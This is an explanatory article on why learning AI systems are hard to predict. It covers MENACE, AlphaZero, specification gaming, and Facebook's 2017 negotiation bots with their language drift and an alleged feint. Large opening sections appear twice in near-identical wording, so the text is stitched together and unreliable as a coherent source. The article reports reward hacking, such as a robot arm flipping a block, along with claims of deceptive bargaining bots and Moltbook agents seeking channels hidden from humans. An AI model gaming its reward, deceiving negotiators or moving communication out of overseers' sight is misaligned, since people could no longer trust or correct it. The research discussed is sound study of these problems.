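# Why it is hard to know in advance what an AI system will do: invented languages, bluffing in poker and new moves in Go

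## What would it mean to know in advance what an AI system will do?

The predictability of artificial intelligence (AI) is how well people can tell what a system will do before it acts. Engineers can predict what most machines will do by reading their designs. Prediction became a serious problem with systems that learn, because these often reach a goal by means that no designer wrote down. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 examples, from board games to quantum optics, with new first-hand accounts from the scientists involved in 16 of them.

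Three older cases are often cited as examples of unexpected AI behavior. In 2017, chatbots that Facebook researchers had trained to bargain with each other drifted away from ordinary English. Poker programs bluffed although nobody had told them to, and one of them, Libratus, beat leading professionals that same year. In 2016, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts thought was a mistake. To judge how strange these cases are, a reader needs to know how a program can develop a strategy that nobody put into it.

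### Written rules and learned rules

An ordinary program is a list of instructions for doing a task. A modern AI system, as Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), instead learns the task from data or experience, without anyone writing out the steps.

Chess has had strong programs of both sorts, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compares two of them. The version of Stockfish that won the 2016 computer championship scored a position by features that people had devised, such as the worth of each piece, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each feature φᵢ had a weight wᵢ, and the score was the sum of the products wᵢφᵢ. Someone who wondered why Stockfish kept its king behind a row of pawns could find the terms responsible. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at the company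 DeepMind, has no such terms. They gave it the rules of chess and a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (also called weights) that together turn an input into an output. The input is a position, and the output is a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end.

A system's policy is the rule it uses to turn a situation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. People wrote most of Stockfish's policy, while AlphaZero learned its policy through training.

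A much smaller machine shows how that can happen. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built MENACE, a player of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) made out of matchboxes. Michie (1963) explains how it worked in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*. The player who opens can meet 287 essentially different positions, and each had its own box. The box held coloured beads, with one colour for each square worth considering. To get a move, the operator shook and tilted the right box, and the first bead to reach the front gave the square. The beads were the policy, because a colour with a larger share of the box was more likely to be chosen.

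The box for the opening move started with twelve beads, four each for a corner, an edge and the centre, so each opening had a one in three chance. MENACE learned after each game, when Michie changed the beads in every box it had used. He removed the bead that had decided the move if MENACE lost, added one more of the same colour if it drew, and added three if it won. The reward is the number that training is designed to make as large as possible, and here it was the result of the game. If MENACE opened in the centre and won its first game, seven of the fifteen beads would then stand for the centre, a chance of 47 per cent. If it lost, three of eleven would remain, or 27 per cent. Reinforcement learning is training of this kind, by trial and error, in which actions that led to more reward become more likely. The boxes for late positions started with only one bead of each colour, so one defeat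 could remove a move for good.

Michie also had a computer simulate the scheme, playing Nought against Cross at about a game a second. When both sides learned, they came close to expert play within a few hundred games, with no expert to copy. Training in which a system plays or talks with copies or versions of itself is called self-play.

MENACE had no way of looking ahead. A person who thinks "if I go there, she must block here, and then I have two threats" is following possible continuations before choosing an action, which programmers call search. A computer can follow every line of play to its end in noughts and crosses but not in chess, so AlphaZero's search samples them. For each move in training, it ran 800 simulated continuations, which the network steered towards promising moves, and it gave the highest probabilities to the moves it had visited most often.

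Search and learning then improve each other. After each game, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a penalty on large weights. The term (z − v)² measures how far the network's predicted result v was from the actual result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The term −π·log p measures how far the network's move probabilities p were from the search's probabilities π. The formula contains nothing specific to chess. Training teaches the network to guess immediately what the search took 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better guesses.

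### Why the designers have no list of decisions

Michie could have opened every box and written out the whole policy, with the odds for each move in each position. He saw that this was a special case and wrote that the method works if the choice-points are few enough "to be individually listed".

Chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, estimated this by drawing two million positions at random from a larger set that contains all the legal ones, and finding that about 5.5% were legal. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. Even if each game had included two hundred positions that appeared in no other game, training would have covered less than one legal position in 10³⁴. Once a game leaves the familiar openings, the program is therefore nearly always in a position it did not see in training.

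It can play there because it uses the same numbers to work out the answer for every position, instead of keeping a separate box for each. An adjustment that improves one answer therefore shifts others as well. Sharing the numbers also makes the policy hard to read. Michie could count every bead, and each bead meant something by itself, a slightly better chance of opening in the centre, for example. The designers can print out every weight, but a single weight means almost nothing without the rest. Aguirre calls the contents of such a system "inscrutable numbers", and the largest systems have billions or trillions of them.

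The designers can run the program on a position to see what it does there, but the result proves little about what it will do in the next one. Knowing how the program was trained is not enough to predict this either, even in noughts and crosses. Michie ran his simulated learner twice under the same settings against a random opponent, and neither run reached faultless play. He attributed this to reinforcements that were too strong, which let chance events in the early games have a lasting effect on how the learner played. Although he had written every rule of the learning procedure, he diagnosed the problem only after the runs.

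The designers cannot see the boundary between what the system will or can do and what it will not or cannot do, across all the situations it may meet. With MENACE, people could find this boundary by looking in the boxes, since a colour missing from a box meant a move that the machine could not make. Each test of a neural network shows only what it does in one situation, and people have to infer where the boundary lies from the results. This is even harder for chatbots, because their policy turns a text into probabilities for what comes next, and the situations are all the texts that anyone might type.

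### Act, kind, result, limit

An AI system may be predictable in some ways and not in others. Someone who asks what a chess program will do may want to know its next move (the act), the type of play to expect (the kind), how well it will do (the result), or what it will never do or cannot do (the limit). People who disagree about whether AI is predictable are often talking about different items on this list.

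An AI system's individual acts are the hardest thing to predict. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) points out that the developers of AlphaZero, and of the earlier chess computer Deep Blue, did not know what their program would decide on each turn. They could foresee only that it would try to win. Chance is a small part of the reason. AlphaZero chose its moves partly at random in training, to get varied games, but in matches it played the move that its search had visited most. That move follows from the calculation, so nobody knows it until someone does the calculation. A good player will still guess many of the moves correctly. Yampolskiy allows for that, since his claim is about precise and consistent prediction and does not rule out doing better than chance.

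One can predict from AlphaZero's reward alone, before seeing a single game, that it will sacrifice pieces. Stockfish's designers gave each piece a value in points. AlphaZero's reward counts wins, draws and losses, so a knight is worth whatever it adds to the expected result, and in some positions that will be less than AlphaZero can gain by using the time for something other than saving it. AlphaZero does sacrifice pieces in its games. In one that Silver and colleagues printed, it made a quiet rook move and left a knight where Stockfish's king could take it, and the king took it. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* offers a further test of this reasoning.

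## What would it mean to know in advance what an AI system will do?

The predictability of artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people can tell what a system will do before it acts. The question rarely arises with most machines, because an engineer can find out by reading the design. It became serious with systems that learn, because they often reach a goal by means that no designer wrote down. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 examples, from board games to quantum optics, and includes new first-hand accounts from the scientists involved in 16 of them.

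Three older cases are often cited as examples of AI systems behaving unexpectedly. In 2017, chatbots that Facebook researchers had trained to bargain with each other drifted away from ordinary English. Poker programs bluffed although nobody had told them to, and one of them, Libratus, beat leading professionals in 2017. In 2016, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a mistake. To judge how strange these cases are, a reader needs to know how a program can develop a strategy that nobody put into it.

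### Written rules and learned rules

An ordinary program is a list of instructions for doing a task. Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that a modern AI system instead learns the task from data or experience, without anyone writing out the steps.

Chess has had strong programs of both sorts, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compares one of each. The version of Stockfish that won the 2016 computer championship scored a position by features that people had devised, such as the worth of each piece, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each feature φᵢ had a weight wᵢ, and the score was the sum of the products wᵢφᵢ. Someone who wondered why Stockfish kept its king behind a row of pawns could find the terms responsible. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at the company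 DeepMind, has no such terms. They gave it the rules of chess and a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers (also called weights) that together turn an input into an output. The input is a position, and the output is a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end.

A system's policy is the rule by which it turns a situation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. People wrote most of Stockfish's policy, while AlphaZero developed its own through training.

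MENACE, a much smaller machine, shows how that can happen. The British researcher Donald Michie built it out of matchboxes in 1961 to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), and described how it worked in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963). It had one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions that the opening player can meet. Each box held coloured beads, with one colour for each square worth considering. To get a move, the operator shook and tilted the box for the current position, and the colour of the first bead to reach the front gave the square. The beads were the policy, since a colour with a larger share of the box was more likely to be picked.

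The opening box started with twelve beads, four each for a corner, an edge and the centre, so each opening had a one in three chance. After each game, Michie changed the beads in every box that had been used. For a loss he removed the bead that had decided the move, for a draw he added one more of the same colour, and for a win he added three. If MENACE opened its first game in the centre and won, seven of the fifteen beads would then stand for the centre, a chance of 47 per cent. If it lost, three of eleven would, or 27 per cent. The boxes for the last positions started with only one bead of each colour, so a single loss could remove a move for good. This kind of training, by trial and error, is called reinforcement learning. It makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward is the number that training tries to make as large as possible, and here it was the result of the game,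 which set how many beads Michie added or removed.

Michie also simulated the scheme on a computer, which played Nought against Cross at about a game a second. When both sides learned, both came close to expert play within a few hundred games, with no expert to copy. Training in which a system plays or talks with copies or versions of itself is called self-play.

MENACE could not look ahead. A person who thinks "if I go there, she must block here, and then I have two threats" is following possible continuations before choosing an action, which programmers call search. A computer can follow every line of play to its end in noughts and crosses but not in chess, so AlphaZero's search samples them. For each move in training, it ran 800 simulated continuations, which the network steered towards promising moves. The moves that the search visited most often got the highest probabilities.

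Search and learning then improve each other. Training adjusts the network's numbers to shrink (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a penalty on large weights. The term (z − v)² measures how far the network's predicted result v missed the actual result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The term −π·log p measures how far the network's move probabilities p fell from the probabilities π that the search arrived at. The formula includes nothing about chess pieces or strategy. The network learns to guess immediately what the search took 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better guesses.

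### Why the designers have no list of decisions

Michie could have opened every box and written out the whole policy, listing the odds for each move in every position. He recognized that this was a special case, and wrote that the method works if the choice-points are few enough "to be individually listed".

Chess has far too many positions for a program to meet them all in training. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) bases its estimate on two million positions drawn at random from a larger set that contains all the legal ones. About 5.5 per cent of the sample was legal. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. Even if each game had passed through two hundred positions that no other game reached, training would have covered less than one legal position in 10³⁴. Once a game leaves the familiar openings, the program is therefore nearly always in a position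 it never reached in training.

It can play there because it uses the same weights to work out the answer for every position, instead of keeping a separate box for each. An adjustment that improves one answer therefore shifts others as well, which also makes the policy so hard to read. The designers can print out every weight, just as Michie could count every bead, but a single weight means almost nothing without the rest, whereas a bead means something by itself (a slightly better chance of opening in the centre). Aguirre calls the contents of such a system "inscrutable numbers", and the largest systems have billions or trillions of them.

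The designers can run the program on a position to see what it does there, but that proves little about what it will do in the next one. Knowing how the program was trained doesn't solve this problem, even for noughts and crosses. Michie had written every rule of his simulated learner's training procedure, but he still found out how well it would play by running it. He ran it twice against a random opponent, and neither run reached faultless play. He thought the reinforcements were too strong, so that the program reached premature conclusions and never fully corrected them.

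The designers cannot see the system's boundary, which is the line between what it will or can do and what it will not or cannot do, over all the situations it may meet. People could read MENACE's boundary from its boxes, since a colour missing from a box meant a move that the machine could not make. Each test of a neural network shows what it does in one situation, and people have to infer where the boundary lies between the tested situations. The task is harder still for chatbots, because their policy turns a text into probabilities for what comes next, and the situations are all the texts that anyone might type.

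### Act, kind, result, limit

People can still predict a lot about AI systems. Someone who asks what a chess program will do may want to know its next move (the act), the type of play to expect (the kind), how well it will do (the result), or what it will never do or cannot do (the limit). Two people can disagree about whether AI is predictable because they have different questions in mind.

The hardest thing to predict about an AI system is the specific action it will take. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out that the developers of AlphaZero, and of the earlier chess computer Deep Blue, did not know what their program would decide on each turn, only that it would try to win. Chance explains little of this. AlphaZero chose its moves partly at random in training, but in matches it played the move that its search had visited most. The calculation determines that move,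 but nobody knows what it is until someone runs the calculation. A good player will still guess many of the moves. Yampolskiy's claim concerns only precise and consistent prediction, so it allows for guesses that are better than chance.

We can predict from AlphaZero's reward alone, before seeing any of its games, that it will sacrifice pieces. Stockfish's designers gave each piece a value in points, but AlphaZero's reward counts only wins, draws and losses. A knight is therefore worth whatever it adds to the expected result, and in some positions that will be less than the value of the move needed to save it. AlphaZero did sacrifice pieces in its games. In one that Silver and colleagues printed, it made a quiet rook move and let Stockfish's king take a knight.

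The same reasoning applies to games that nobody has played. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), researchers retrained the program from scratch under altered rules, including a version of chess in which players may capture their own pieces. AlphaZero made such captures, in one example to open an attack on the enemy king. Anyone who knew the reward and the new rule could have expected captures of this kind, but would have been unlikely to predict that particular one. Even to predict a general kind of move, a forecaster must first think of it.

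The prediction that AlphaZero will beat an amateur is a forecast of the result, and it is the safest of the forecasts that rest on experience. In a hundred games against Stockfish, itself far stronger than any human, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. A spectator can predict that it will beat an amateur without knowing what moves it will make. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". The two are compatible because a strong player can reach the same result against many different moves by the opponent, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how the game will unfold. But the forecast is only as reliable as the program's record, which covers only the opponents it has met.

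The limit that AlphaZero will never make an illegal chess move is enforced by its code. Its network gives probabilities for 4,672 conceivable moves, most of them illegal in any given position. Before the program picks one, it sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest. This guarantee holds in all 10⁴⁴ positions and would hold even for an untrained network. It depends on the rule-checking code being correct, which people can verify by reading that code. No comparable mechanism supports the claim that AlphaZero will never lose to an amateur, which is a forecast about the result of every game that anyone could ever play.

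### Emergent, unexpected, unacceptable

By about the fifteenth game of its first tournament, MENACE was opening only in a corner, which Michie had not specified. Behaviour is emergent when training or search produced it and no designer specified it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) uses the word in much the same way, for behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

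Other writers define emergence more strictly. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) reviews definitions that tie emergence to an observer's surprise, which have the awkward consequence that predicting emergence is a contradiction in terms. *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) recounts a test by Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in which an observer must know the design completely and yet describe the behaviour in a different language from the one used for the design. MENACE would probably pass, since observers say it likes corners, while its design is described in terms of beads.

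The plain sense of "emergent" is practical because it leaves open whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour. During self-play, AlphaZero arrived at each of the twelve openings that human players use most. No designer had specified them, but this need not surprise anyone, since people had already found those openings good. Bommasani and colleagues describe a behaviour that was not anticipated: the language model GPT-3 could take on a new task from a description in its prompt, though its makers had not trained it specifically to do so. Both behaviours are emergent in the plain sense, which implies nothing about suddenness or intention.

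Surprise is also a poor guide to whether a behaviour is welcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward increased with the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward as written in a way that defeats its purpose. The paper places it on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's famous move, because in both cases the learning algorithm worked properly and found a solution that people had not considered. The difference is that only the reward in Go matched what people wanted. Someone has to say what the task was for, because Krakovna and colleagues report no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

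An unexpected act is even weaker evidence of what a system is pursuing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that purposeful behaviour tempts people to talk of desire, fear or resentment where optimisation may explain it. A spectator who assumed that chess programs avoid giving up pieces might have concluded that the one that abandoned its knight had some other aim, but the sacrifice served the only aim its training had rewarded. Flipping the block also served the system's reward, but it exposed a gap between that reward and what the people who wrote it wanted. Some odd moves are simply errors, since a network's estimates are approximate and can be wrong. An outside observer who sees only a single act may be unable to tell which of these explanations is right.

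## Did Facebook's bargaining bots invent a language?

The garbled messages that made Facebook's chatbots famous were a by-product of a bargaining experiment. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues wanted to build a program that could negotiate with people in ordinary English. Two team members, Mike Lewis and Dhruv Batra, later had to explain to the press what had happened.

### A game of books, hats and balls

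Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and must agree on how to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, and the full set is worth 10 points to each player. They cannot both score 10, because some items have value for both. The players chat until one declares a deal, and then each separately enters what the deal was. Both score zero if their entries conflict or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

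Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people hired online. The pairs reached a deal 80.1 per cent of the time and scored 6.0 points on average. A neural network then learned to predict these conversations word by word, given what the items were worth to one player. The bot wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, partly because it favoured probable wording. People have only a few ways of saying yes but many ways of making a counter-offer, so any one way of agreeing is often more probable than any one counter-offer.

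To make it bargain better, the researchers turned to reinforcement learning. The bot held a whole conversation with another bot, and its points from the deal were the reward. Training then pushed the probability of each word it had written up or down, with a strength of

γ^(T − t) · (r − μ)

where r is the bot's score, μ is the running average of scores so far, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the position of the word. The factor γ was 0.95, which gives later words more of the credit. Suppose the bot scores 8 when the average is 5. Its last word, if that ends the dialogue, gets a credit of 3, and a word twenty places earlier gets 3 × 0.95²⁰, or about 1.1, so both become more likely. If it had scored 2, both would have become less likely. Nothing in the formula depends on grammar, or on what a word normally means.

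The researchers also added search. Before each message, the bot generated ten candidates and simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each one, writing both sides' words itself. It scored these continuations, marking down endings in which the two sides might enter different deals, and sent the candidate with the best average. The imitation bot and the reinforcement learning bot could each run with or without search, so there were four versions to compare.

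### Why the messages drifted away from English

Lewis and colleagues found that when both bots learned from their conversations, the messages moved away from human language. They report this in one sentence, without measurements, but the training procedure suggests how it could happen.

At first both bots imitate people. They pick words partly at random, so one occasionally writes something odd, such as the same word twice. If that conversation ends in a good deal, every word the bot wrote gets credit, whether or not it helped, and the odd wording becomes a little more common. The partner is learning too, and as it sees the wording more often, it can learn which deals tend to follow. Once it responds to the odd wording as well as it would to a proper sentence, the wording no longer loses the bot points, since a shared code may work as well as English for dividing up hats. "There was no reward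 to sticking to English language," Batra told the magazine Fast Co. Design, in an interview that Snopes quotes.

*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) describes another cause. The same weights controlled what the bot asked for and how it phrased the request, so an adjustment that made it hold out for more hats could also damage its grammar.

The researchers made two changes. They froze the partner, so the learning bot always practised with the same imitation of a human player. A frozen partner cannot learn new wording, so the bot had to stay intelligible to it to get good deals. They also updated the bot once on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates, to keep its writing closer to the way people write.

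These changes limited the drift but did not end it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing among at each step. On human dialogues that the researchers had kept out of training, it rose from 5.47 for the imitation bot to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues point out that some of this increase may come from new bargaining decisions rather than worse English. Few of the people who later negotiated with the bots seemed to realize they were talking to machines.

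Later systems dealt with the problem more directly by separating strategy from wording. Yarats and Lewis built a bot that chose a code for the intended effect of its message and then turned the code into a sentence. Reinforcement learning could change only the choice of code. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a bot that used labels people can read, such as "propose" with a price attached, and took its wording from sentences people had written. Both bots got better at bargaining and kept to readable language.

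Drift is not inevitable even when both sides learn. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had copies of the language model GPT-3.5 play the same game with each other. After each round of 500 games, they trained the model on the dialogues that had scored above average, for up to ten rounds. Their main experiments used no frozen partner and no human dialogues from the game. People could still bargain with the trained model, and its average score with them rose from 0.8 to 4.9, though its vocabulary shrank. Liao and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, but their experiment does not show which is right. Ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to adapt to each other in ways that made them worse at playing with anyone else, or better language models may be less prone to drift.

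### Good against a bot, less good against people

Lewis and colleagues tested all four versions of their bot against the imitation bot and against people. The table lists the bot's average score first and its partner's second. A failed negotiation counts as zero for both.

| Version | Against the imitation bot | Deals reached | Against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
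| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With search | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The full version, with both the extra training and the search, beat the imitation bot by 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people it led by only 4.6 to 4.2. It averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, but only 57.2 per cent of the negotiations ended in one, which pulled down its overall average. The plain imitation bot had earned slightly more against people, 4.7 points. The full version came out ahead of its human partners because they scored much less than the imitation bot's partners had, 4.2 points against 5.8. The bot was rewarded for its own points, not its lead, so by that measure the extra training and search did not help it against people.

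The bot practised against an imitation of human players that gave in easily, so repeating a demand was a good way to beat it. People often preferred to walk away with nothing. In an example from *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis's slides about the experiment, one side announces four times that it will take the balls and the hat, while the other asks whether its opponent is reading the messages at all. Search had the same weakness as training, because the bot simulated replies using its own imitation of human players.

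Another habit probably had the same origin. The full version would start a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that begin this way often come at the end, and the partner rarely goes on bargaining, so a simulated partner would tend to accept whatever came next. Lewis and colleagues offer this as one explanation and report that real partners found the habit frustrating.

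Facebook announced that its best bot had matched human negotiators. This is a fair description of the two sides' scores, but the announcement left out how often the talks failed.

GPT-3.5 improved in nearly the opposite way. It learned to follow the rules and complete deals, but showed little sign of having learned to bargain harder. When Liao and colleagues left out the failed negotiations, its scores against people no longer rose with training (the correlation fell from 0.29 to −0.04).

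### The worthless books

The 2017 paper claims that the bots "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. Lewis and colleagues report many cases and print one.

The pool contained four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the bot, and the books and the ball were worth nothing, so the two hats would give it the maximum score of 10. To the human, each book was worth 1 point, and each hat and the ball were worth 2. The bot opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. The human refused, saying the ball wasn't going to give them anything. The bot then asked for just the hats, and the human agreed, which gave the bot 10 points and the human 6.

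The researchers thought the bot feigned interest in the books so it could give them up later and appear to compromise. Human negotiators use this tactic too. It could work because a partner who has just won four books may feel less need to fight for a hat. Facebook said nobody had programmed the bot to do this.

But the bot never said that it valued the books. It asked for too much and then for less. Taken literally, the only false statement about values came from the human, for whom the ball was worth 2 points. The bot's reward also suggests a more ordinary explanation. Getting the worthless books neither added nor subtracted points, so a simulated ending in which the partner gave up "everything else" scored the same 10 as one in which the bot got only the hats. The bot would have had no reason to leave the books out unless its simulated partners were more likely to refuse a request that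 included them. With only five simulations for each candidate, chance could easily have decided between the two requests.

To show that the opening request worked as a feint, someone would have to compare it with games in which the bot immediately asks for only the hats. The human might well have accepted that, since the 6 points would have been the same. Lewis and colleagues report no such comparison and do not count the cases. They write that deceit requires forming a hypothesis about the other side's beliefs, but their search simulated what a partner would write next. That may capture some effects of a partner's beliefs without representing the beliefs. The evidence supports calling this a bargaining tactic that nobody programmed, but it does not establish that the bot was trying to mislead anyone. Lewis is a little more cautious in the slides, where he heads another example "apparently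 deliberately deceptive".

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the same game and three other conversational tasks, and their results depended on how they measured deception. The bargaining game had the highest rate of the four, about 40 per cent, when a second model judged whether each message was deceptive, but the lowest score when they measured how far the listener's beliefs had moved from the truth.

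Liao and colleagues found that false or inconsistent messages fell from 27 per cent to 6 per cent with self-play, and they contrast this with the 2017 result. The two findings conflict less than that contrast suggests. Liao and colleagues counted misstated values, impossible proposals and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed, but their count would not have included a request for worthless books. Many of the early cases they counted were probably blunders by a model that could not keep track of the game.

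### How one sentence became a panic

Lewis and colleagues did not print the famous transcript. All the dialogues in their paper are readable, and their only comment on drift in the bots' language is that updating both bots "led to divergence from human language". Facebook used more exciting wording in its announcement of 14 June 2017, adding that the bots had "developed their own language for negotiating".

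The press noticed quickly. By 16 June, Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) was quoting an Atlantic article by Adrienne LaFrance, who had found "a buried line" about the language in Facebook's report. Readers wanted to know what the language looked like, and on 20 June LaFrance published the transcript in a second article, which Nextgov also published as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). She presented it as a negotiation that Facebook had observed. It seems to have come from the laboratory, because Lewis's slides show most of the same lines shortly before the two remedies for drift.

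In the transcript, a bot called Bob writes messages such as "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The other bot, Alice, answers "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating "to me". Batra suggested that repetition could stand for quantity, so saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of something. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) translates "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else."

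That reading fits Bob's messages fairly well, since the number of times "i" appears changes from one to the next. It fits Alice's badly, because "to me" appears about eight times in a typical message and the pool never held more than seven items. Several of her messages also break off at "to", which looks more like a loop cut off by a length limit than a number. Neither LaFrance nor Lewis gives the items, the values or the final deal for this conversation, so readers can't check a translation.

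A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal, but that is weak evidence that the messages carried meaning. There are 24 ways to divide two books, one hat and three balls, so two bots choosing at random would enter the same deal about once in 24 games. Two bots that had learned a fixed way to divide the items could agree far more often, even if their messages carried no information.

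Whether the result counts as a language depends partly on the definition. LaFrance put the question to Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, whose answers appear in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. He thought the word was reasonable in the loose sense of "machine language". He doubted that the bots had anything like a new human language, with its structure of words, phrases and sentences, but said there was too little information to be sure. The published evidence supports at most a shared shorthand, perhaps a partly broken one.

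The alarming version of the story took another month to develop. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own* (Sneha, 2017) traces its progress. On 14 July, Fast Co. Design asked whether people should stop AI from inventing languages, and described the bots' drift as the result of a programming mistake. The next day Elon Musk called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization, and later that month he argued publicly about it with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Between 30 July and 1 August, news sites around the world reported that Facebook had shut its bots down. One of the headlines Gizmodo collected was "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language".

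Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a post quoted by Business Standard (2017). Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The headlines had a small basis in fact. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments in which the bots drifted and continued with the remedies in place. Lewis pointed out that researchers routinely stop jobs on their machines without anyone calling it shutting down AI.

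The story came back in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, seemed to ask in their posts for private channels that humans couldn't read. Kahn explains that the resemblance is superficial. The language of Facebook's bots had drifted because training rewarded whatever got them a deal. The agents on Moltbook were no longer learning from their actions, and were probably imitating the AI agents depicted in their training texts. Batra noted that those texts no doubt included news coverage of his own experiment.

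### What the researchers could have expected

Lewis told Snopes that the drift was "not important or particularly surprising". There was good reason to expect it, since the bots got no reward for keeping to English, and Lewis and colleagues cite two papers from earlier in 2017 in which bots had invented codes through reinforcement learning. Ryan Lowe, then an intern at OpenAI, called it a "very general phenomenon" in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*. Even so, the team tried training both bots and froze one of them after seeing what happened. Some drift from English was predictable, but nobody claims to have predicted that a bot would start repeating "i".

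Deceptive bargaining was predictable in a weaker sense. Anyone could have worked out from the rules of the game that a deceptive message might earn a high reward. Lewis and colleagues make this point when explaining their search method, although they wrote the paper after the experiment. They add that the imitation bot would rarely produce such a message, because the people in the data were mostly honest. But a possible reward for deception does not mean that a bot will become more deceptive. The GPT-3.5 bots had the same scoring rule and ended up making fewer false statements than they started with.

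The practice scores were the least useful for predicting how the bot would do with people. The full version failed to reach a deal in 5.6 per cent of its negotiations with the imitation bot, but in 42.8 per cent of those with people.

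## When do AI agents make up their own codes, and can people read them?

The Facebook bots started with English and drifted away from it. In other experiments, the agents (programs that choose actions) start with only a set of meaningless symbols, so any meaning the symbols acquire comes from training. Many of these experiments build on a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969.

### A game with many equally good codes

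One player, the sender, sees an object and sends a symbol. The other, the receiver, sees only the symbol and picks an object. Both get a point if the receiver picks the object that the sender saw.

With three objects and three symbols, a sender's rule assigns one symbol to each object, so there are 3³ = 27 possible rules. Three of them use the same symbol for every object, so the receiver can only guess and, if the objects come up equally often, is right a third of the time. Eighteen rules use two symbols, so two objects share one, and the best possible receiver is right two-thirds of the time. The other six give each object its own symbol, and with any of them a receiver using the matching rule is always right. With ten objects and ten symbols, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 such rules.

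Which of these codes the players settle on depends on chance. Suppose both players begin by choosing at random, and their first success comes when the sender happens to use the second symbol for a hat. Reinforcement learning makes both players slightly more likely to repeat those choices, and each further success strengthens the pairing. A different lucky guess could have led to a different code. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) defines two senders' codes as equivalent if some one-to-one relabelling φ of the symbols turns one into the other, so that π₁(o) = φ(π₂(o)) for everything o that a sender may see. If the receiver's rule changes to match, the players act as before and earn the same reward.

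Someone who knows the rules can therefore predict that training will push the players towards an unambiguous code, and how well they will do if they reach one, but can't tell from the rules which symbol will stand for the hat.

### Why few of these codes resemble a language

In June 2017, the month of Facebook's announcement, Kottur, Moura and colleagues, including Dhruv Batra of the bargaining team, published a more elaborate version of the game in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. One bot questioned another about a hidden object. There were 64 possible objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. The questioner had to report two of these attributes, and only the questioner knew which two. Each bot spoke twice, one symbol at a time. Both received +1 if the report was right and −10 if it was wrong.

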